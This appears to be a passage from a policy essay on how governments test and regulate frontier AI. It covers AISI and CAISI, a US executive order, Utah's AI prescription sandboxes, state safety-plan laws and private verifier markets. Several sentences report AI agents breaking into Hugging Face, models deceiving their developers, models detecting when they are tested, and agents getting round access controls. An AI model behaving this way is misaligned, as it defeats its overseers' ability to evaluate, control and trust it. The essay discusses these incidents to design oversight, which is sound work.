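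Cavanaugh and Camilleri would make AISI less dependent on early access to models. They want it to study how outsiders could verify what a laboratory or country is doing, and how to trace the actions of AI agents. They also want it to help private testing firms grow. The research could continue whatever the US government decided, but it can't replace a warning about a particular model before it is released.

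### CAISI's agreements

The Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. In its October paper, AISI calls a partner the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence". This appears to be another name for CAISI, in line with the presidential order that renamed the technology.

The institute has continued its testing through these changes, including the change of name. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed under Biden to give it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, although NIST later took the announcement down, according to CIO Dive. The tests focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. CAISI therefore has access to models from five of the largest developers, with roughly an eighth of AISI's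 budget. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements did not require anyone to publish the results.

Obernolte's bill would make CAISI permanent in law, so a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it with a memo. Permanence alone would not give CAISI power over companies, and it might still need their agreement to test each model.

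### Who decides under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, creating a second route for testing models before release. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives most decisions to security agencies and the Treasury and doesn't mention CAISI.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who else has a say |
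|---|---|---|
| How to measure models' hacking ability, in a classified test | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA | White House advisers; NIST |
| Which models count as "covered frontier models" | Director of the NSA | White House advisers; CISA; other defence officials |
| Whether to submit a model | The developer | Nobody, formally |
| Which "trusted partners" get a covered model early | The developer and the government together | Not specified |
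| Whether to release a model | The developer | The order authorises no licence or permit |

A participating developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids. The public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*.

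A model is "covered" only because of its hacking ability, so the order would not require review of one that was mediocre at finding software flaws but very good at helping somebody grow a dangerous virus. The government could still learn about biological risks through CAISI's agreements, which address them, but the order gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a right to be consulted. Congress's researchers also note that the order provides no new money and that its review may miss risks if developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short.

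The order does more for defenders. Within 30 days, officials had to help critical organisations, including rural hospitals, get cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, the covered models. The Treasury also had to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology objected that neither AI nor cybersecurity is a core skill of the Treasury, and blamed the department's leading role on earlier cuts to the cyber agencies.

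The system is voluntary on paper but may not be in practice. TechTarget doubted that a company bidding for federal contracts could comfortably refuse. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had started choosing which organisations could use the newest models, which the laboratories used to decide. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve releases. But the government had already used export controls to make Anthropic suspend models, so a laboratory that refused a voluntary review would know that officials had other ways to restrict its models.

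Informal pressure works quickly and gives Washington access that AISI can't count on, but it leaves everyone else unsure of the rules. The White House finished the details of the review framework in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A startup couldn't tell what its model would have to pass, and Congress couldn't easily tell whether officials treated one company more harshly than another. Compulsory testing under a published law would probably burden some companies less.

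### Promoting and policing a technology

CAISI tests American models and also defends American companies against foreign rules. AISI has no duty to defend companies, but the department it belongs to promotes AI adoption.

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage private nuclear power and license the reactors. Critics accused it of playing down doubts about reactor safety, including whether emergency cooling would work. Congress abolished it in 1974, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency.

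In 1996, Congress changed the wording of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) mandate to remove its duty to promote aviation, but left the agency's structure in place. The change came months after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Lawmakers said they meant only to deal with a public perception of conflict, not to change the agency's organisation or functions.

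Neither reform fully solved the problem. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that nuclear regulators still had some of the old promotional attitude. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency's problem was more a shortage of independent expertise than the wording of its mandate. AISI and CAISI have the same weakness because they need AI companies' help to test those companies' models.

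Separation can also make a regulator too cautious. People blame a regulator responsible only for safety when accidents happen but don't credit it when a useful reactor opens on time, so it has a strong incentive to ask for more studies. American utilities ordered almost no reactors for decades after the late 1970s. High costs and weak demand for electricity explain much of that, but Congress was concerned enough about the regulator's caution that in 2024 it told the agency its mission includes not limiting nuclear power unnecessarily.

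The comparison fails in several ways. The nuclear commission and the FAA could refuse a licence, so a bias towards industry could put an unsafe reactor or aircraft into service. AISI and CAISI only test and advise, so the worst effect of such a bias would be a softened report or a badly chosen test, which is still serious but easier for other testers to discover. The nuclear commission also had many reactor experts in its own laboratories, whereas most experts on frontier AI work for companies. Splitting a body of a hundred people into promoters and testers might leave neither half with enough experts. Governments also cannot put the promotion of AI into one agency, because health, education and defence ministries all want to use it.

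So keeping a few jobs separate is more urgent than a complete break-up. The people who test a model shouldn't also have to sell it abroad, as CAISI's staff in effect must. The NSA's dual role deserves at least as much attention. It defends American systems but also spies on foreign ones, so it may prefer to exploit a newly discovered flaw before anyone fixes it.

### Choices in designing a testing body

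**Legal footing.** Ministers created AISI without an act of Parliament and could close or rename it without one. A statute would protect its existence and could guarantee its right to report to Parliament. The statute would need to leave out AISI's testing methods, because hacking tests from 2024 would be of little use for assessing models from 2026.

A public institute will never match what the frontier laboratories pay. AISI has recruited anyway, probably in part because its staff see the strongest models early and their findings reach ministers. If so, AISI would lose staff as well as information if it lost access to those models, and higher salaries would only partly make up for it. Short contracts make recruitment easier, but they also mean many testers will soon be looking for work at the companies they test.

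An institute inside a ministry can warn the minister quickly, as AISI did in its letter, but the minister decides what to do with the warning. Burnham asked for the letter to be published because it suited his argument. A more independent institute, whose director had a fixed term and a right to publish, could also release a letter that embarrassed the government.

Publishing every detail of a test could teach criminals how to attack, and it would give away the questions for the next model. But if everything is kept secret, nobody can tell whether the testers are any good. A reasonable compromise is to publish a short result for every model within a set time, including which tests the company refused or cut short. Byrne complained to the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. An institute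 that relies on companies' goodwill is badly placed to resist requests for redactions, which is a further argument for some legal backing.

Of the powers a testing institute might have, the power to delay a release is the most likely to slow the spread of AI, and a deadline would do most to prevent that. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger usually notify the government and wait 30 days, and can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information. An AI law could likewise let a release proceed after 30 days unless the testers had found a specific danger and described it in writing. The 30 days should start only when the testers have all the information they need, or a company could use up the time by answering slowly.

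A 30-day wait would use up between a seventh and a quarter of closed models' lead over open-weight models in hacking. Hospitals that need the new model to find security flaws in their own systems should get access during the 30 days.

The body that tests AI models need not be the one that decides whether they can be released. If AISI could block a release itself, companies might tell its staff less. A separate regulator could decide after reading AISI's report, but companies would soon understand that whatever they told AISI could reach the regulator. They would probably still be more open with testers who couldn't punish them, as airlines are with accident investigators. For the few models that could do the most damage, it seems worth accepting some loss of openness so that someone can block their release.

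## Rules built to change

A law that lets officials hold back a model has to define which models it covers, and that definition can go out of date within a year or two. The EU, South Korea and California all rely on how much computation a developer used to train the model. This number is fairly easy to check, and it was a reasonable guide to a model's abilities when most progress came from larger training runs. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training. One method is *inference-time scaling*, which lets a finished model use more computation to work through intermediate steps before it answers.

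Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and another uses 12 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Only the second exceeds the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. But if a criminal lets the first model work on a hospital's network for a hundred times as long, it may well find more flaws than the second. Xavier (2026) concludes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that rules tied only to training scale are likely to be incomplete. Training computation can still help a regulator decide which models to look at first, as long as someone can add a model that falls below the threshold but still needs review.

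Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the wider problem of choosing between regulating early and waiting for good evidence. It closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma. Lawmakers can ease the dilemma by deciding in advance how a rule will change. The table shows four ways to do this and how much experience there is with each for AI.

| Design | What can change without a new law | Use for AI by early December 2026 | Evidence of results |
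|---|---|---|---|
| Staged permission | How closely people supervise a product | Running in Utah | Early data, from full supervision only |
| Disclosure, incident reports and audits | Each company's safety plan | In force in California; New York and Illinois follow in 2027 | Too new to judge |
| Delegated definitions, review dates and expiry clauses | What the rule covers, and for how long | In EU, California and Utah law | Mixed record in other fields |
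| Competing private verifiers | How verifiers check a product | On paper, apart from small steps in Utah | A good experiment on pollution audits |

### Loosening supervision in stages

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, in which it can sign an agreement to set aside a state rule for one company's product. The agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement lasts at most 12 months, and the office may extend it twice.

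Nolla Health started a pilot under this scheme on 5 October 2026. Its AI system diagnoses mild to moderate acne in adults and prescribes creams and gels. A patient pays $4.99 a month, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The system may not prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer to a physician anyone who is pregnant, breastfeeding or severely affected. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describes the stages:

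| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral | None stated |

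To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and its physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If a patient comes to serious harm, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm, which gives the company a reason to be careful at every stage.

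The two safety targets provide less evidence of safety than they seem to. If none of 100 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%, and with 500 patients it could still be as high as 0.6%. Acne creams rarely cause serious harm, so even a poor tool could easily meet these targets.

Agreement with physicians is more informative, but a physician who sees the AI's answer first may go along with it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* provides a useful check by asking companies to publish how often physicians disagree with the AI, compared with how often they disagree with each other. If two physicians working separately differ on 8% of cases but differ from the AI on only 2%, they are probably deferring to it. Nolla could avoid the problem by having one of its two reviewers choose a treatment before seeing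 the AI's choice.

Agreement under those conditions, a low rate of harmful disagreements, and evidence some weeks later that patients' skin had improved would be better grounds for loosening supervision. The results should also hold for each kind of patient. Utah learned a similar lesson from an older pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions that a physician has already written. At first the pilot could move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, so 240 easy renewals and ten difficult ones could have been enough to loosen supervision of both kinds. The state now requires 250 within each group of medicines before that group can advance. It has also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart-rhythm medicine.

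Supervision should tighten not only after a serious injury but also when the underlying model is updated, because physicians approved the work of the old version, or when referrals to physicians suddenly fall. Otherwise, Stage 3 will miss many problems. If the tool serves 1,000 patients in a month and makes a harmful mistake with two of them, a random 10% sample will miss both about 81% of the time. Reviewing every side effect helps when patients notice something wrong, but a patient whose rosacea the tool has mistaken for acne may just stop using the cream without reporting a problem. Physicians could catch more mistakes by reviewing a larger share of unusual cases.

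### What Utah has learned so far

Nolla can't reach stage 3 before the end of December, so nobody knows yet how its lightest supervision works. Doctronic's pilot has been running since January. In May the state published five months of results, all from the first phase, when a physician approves every renewal. TechTarget reports that physicians agreed with the AI's renewals in most cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. The state has since begun an independent review.

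An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases. To show that the system gets patients their medicines sooner, the office will need to compare them with similar patients at ordinary clinics.

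In April, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for an immediate suspension, and the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician still reviewed every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it did not address the board's main worry, that the AI would later authorise renewals by itself. The board has since set up a working group that meets the AI office regularly and comments on new proposals.

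The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued that agreement rates alone don't show that a tool is safe to use independently. A refill request can give a physician a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and a physician who only checks whether the AI followed the guidelines may miss it too. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review becomes intermittent as such pilots advance. The Center for Data Innovation replied, in effect, that a state uses a supervised pilot to find out where a tool needs safeguards. It added that the agreement settles in advance who is responsible, so a pharmacist can fill an AI-approved prescription without risking a licence. Both sides have a point, and the second phase should provide better evidence if the state publishes the bad results as well as the good ones.

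Staged permission has failed once in a different field. California let driverless taxis onto its roads in steps, and in August 2023 regulators allowed the company Cruise to run a paid service in San Francisco at all hours. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused it of misrepresenting what had happened. Staged permission depends on officials seeing accurate records. Utah checks them by auditing companies' figures and having independent firms examine decision logs, with patients' identities removed.

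The length of a permission also matters. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that Texas, Arizona and Delaware have created sandboxes, and that Senator Ted Cruz has proposed a federal one with waivers of up to ten years. Utah's limit is three years, including extensions. A ten-year waiver granted when ChatGPT appeared would run until 2032, long after the tool it covered had gone out of use.

### Publishing plans and reporting accidents

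A sandbox suits a product that officials can watch closely. For frontier models, three American states have instead written laws that require large developers to publish and follow their own safety plans. These laws can stay useful as the technology changes because developers update their plans without the legislature having to amend the law.

- California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law also protects some whistleblowers.
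- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million.
- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

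The same few companies will have to obey all three, unless a federal law overrides them. The companies will probably write one plan and use the shortest reporting deadline everywhere. The fines are small for them, so the rules' effect depends largely on whether customers, journalists and other governments read what they publish.

A company can make its plan easier to comply with by making it vague. If it promises to "take appropriate measures" before it releases a dangerous model, nobody can easily show that it broke the promise. Illinois's audits should help catch a company that ignores a clear plan, but they will do less about a weak plan. A legislature could require each plan to state which test results would stop a release, while letting the company choose the tests.

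Incident reports have a different weakness, because the law has to define an incident. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with some cases where a model deceives its own developer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they injured nobody and did little damage, so California could require a report only if their behaviour counted as that kind of deception. Yet other laboratories could have learned from this near miss. In American aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially since 1976 to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A similar channel for AI companies could supplement the compulsory reports.

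Nobody can say yet whether these laws make AI safer. Only California's is in force, and companies were publishing safety frameworks before it. Even simple disclosure rules are hard to evaluate. Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and in 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that this had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and found no clear effect. A regional salmonella outbreak had distorted the earlier comparison.

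### Definitions, review dates and expiry

A legislature can write the purpose of a rule into law and let an agency fill in the details that will become outdated fastest. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. It can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold. California delegates less. Its Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

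American export controls on computers show the problem with rules that are slow to change. In 1997 Congress required companies to notify the government before selling computers above a set performance level to certain countries. The president could raise the level, but only after telling Congress and waiting 180 days. By 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded that level, and Apple made fun of the rule in its advertisements. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days.

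Even an agency with the power to update a threshold may leave it unchanged. In the early 1970s, the US Treasury required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. It then kept that figure for more than half a century, while inflation brought more ordinary payments under the rule. A fixed computation threshold can likewise come to cover too many small companies while missing some dangerous models.

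A *review date* makes somebody look at the rule again, and an *expiry clause* ends the rule unless legislators renew it. Utah's 2024 AI law, which created the state's AI office, was due to expire in 2025. Legislators revised its disclosure rules that year and extended the law to July 2027, which is how such a clause should work. But legislators may miss the date for reasons unrelated to the law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about attacks, lapsed at the end of September 2025, when Congress couldn't agree on a budget. Congress revived it about six weeks later.

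So what happens by default when a rule reaches its date matters more than the date itself. Expiry works well for a temporary permission, because if Utah's officials forget about Nolla, the ordinary medical rules apply again. It works badly for a duty to test frontier models, because a distracted legislature would remove the protection without deciding to. For such a duty, the law could set a review date and keep the old rule in force until somebody replaces it. It could also require the agency to publish its reasons whenever it leaves a threshold unchanged, which would make neglect easier to notice.

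Delegation also carries the opposite danger, that an agency could stretch a definition to cover far more than legislators intended, perhaps including the model behind a hospital's note-taking tool. Legislators can guard against this by setting the outer limits themselves. For example, they might let the agency move a threshold up or down but bar it from covering companies below a certain revenue.

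### Private verifiers that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic would delegate even more. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they propose that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. An AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would check the results and take away the licence of any regulator that fell short.

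For hospital note-taking tools, the government might require that no more than one note in 100,000 lead to a wrong dosage. One private regulator might have doctors read samples of notes, while another writes software that compares each note with the recording. If the software works better or costs less, tool makers will move to that regulator, and nobody has to amend a law. Private regulators can also pay experts more than a ministry can, which would ease a problem that AISI and CAISI both have.

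If developers can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The pressure on regulators to be lenient could be stronger in AI because there are so few frontier developers. A regulator with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income if it offended one and that client left.

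There is good evidence on how to reduce this pressure, though it comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just inside the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with 473 factories. For a random half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

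However, random assignment removes much of the competition that was meant to produce better methods. A government could keep some of it by having regulators compete for licences and giving the most accurate ones more assignments. Developers would still have no say in who checks them. Pollution and wrong dosages are easy to measure again, so the government can check a regulator's accuracy. But a licensed regulator whose clients have caused no catastrophe in five years may be excellent or merely lucky. For rare disasters, the government would have to judge a regulator by its methods, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

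No government has set up a full regulatory market for AI. A California bill, SB 813, would have created something close to one, but it stalled in 2025. Utah took a small step in October, when it announced in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* that outside evaluators approved by its AI office would vet new proposals before a pilot starts.

### When nobody can forecast progress

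All of these designs need a timetable, and the right timetable depends on how fast AI improves. Xavier's framework for ministries, courts and other public agencies should remain usable whether progress slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates. It has six parts, which a public hospital group could apply roughly like this:

1. Somebody follows what new models can do, including how long they can work without help.
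2. Managers sort each use by the kind of risk, how sensitive the field is and whether they can reverse a mistake.
3. They write "if-then" rules in advance. If agents start to get round access controls, for example, the hospitals suspend them automatically.
4. They combine several safeguards, such as limited access, activity logs and human review, since any one of them may fail.
5. Each important project has a plan for training staff, changing routines and deciding who can overrule the AI.
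6. Managers review all of this on a fixed cycle, perhaps every three or six months.

If progress slows, the reviews will mostly confirm existing rules and take little besides staff time. If it continues at its current pace, a review every few months should be enough to keep the rules current. If it accelerates, a lot could change between reviews, and the hospitals would have to rely on the if-then rules. Winter and Bullock's radical optionality has a similar aim for national governments.

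But an if-then rule has no effect unless somebody notices that its condition has been met. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so tests before release may not show when a rule should apply. Hospitals would do better to base some of their rules on behaviour they can observe directly, such as an agent trying to open files it doesn't need. A small agency may be unable to keep track of new models, and would then have to share that work with others or rely on a national institute.

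Xavier presents the framework as a synthesis of earlier research and has not tested it. An agency could run a cheap first test using past events. It could give two groups of officials the information that was public in spring 2026, ask one group to write if-then rules with the framework and the other without it, and check which group's rules would have restricted AI agents before the attack on Hugging Face.
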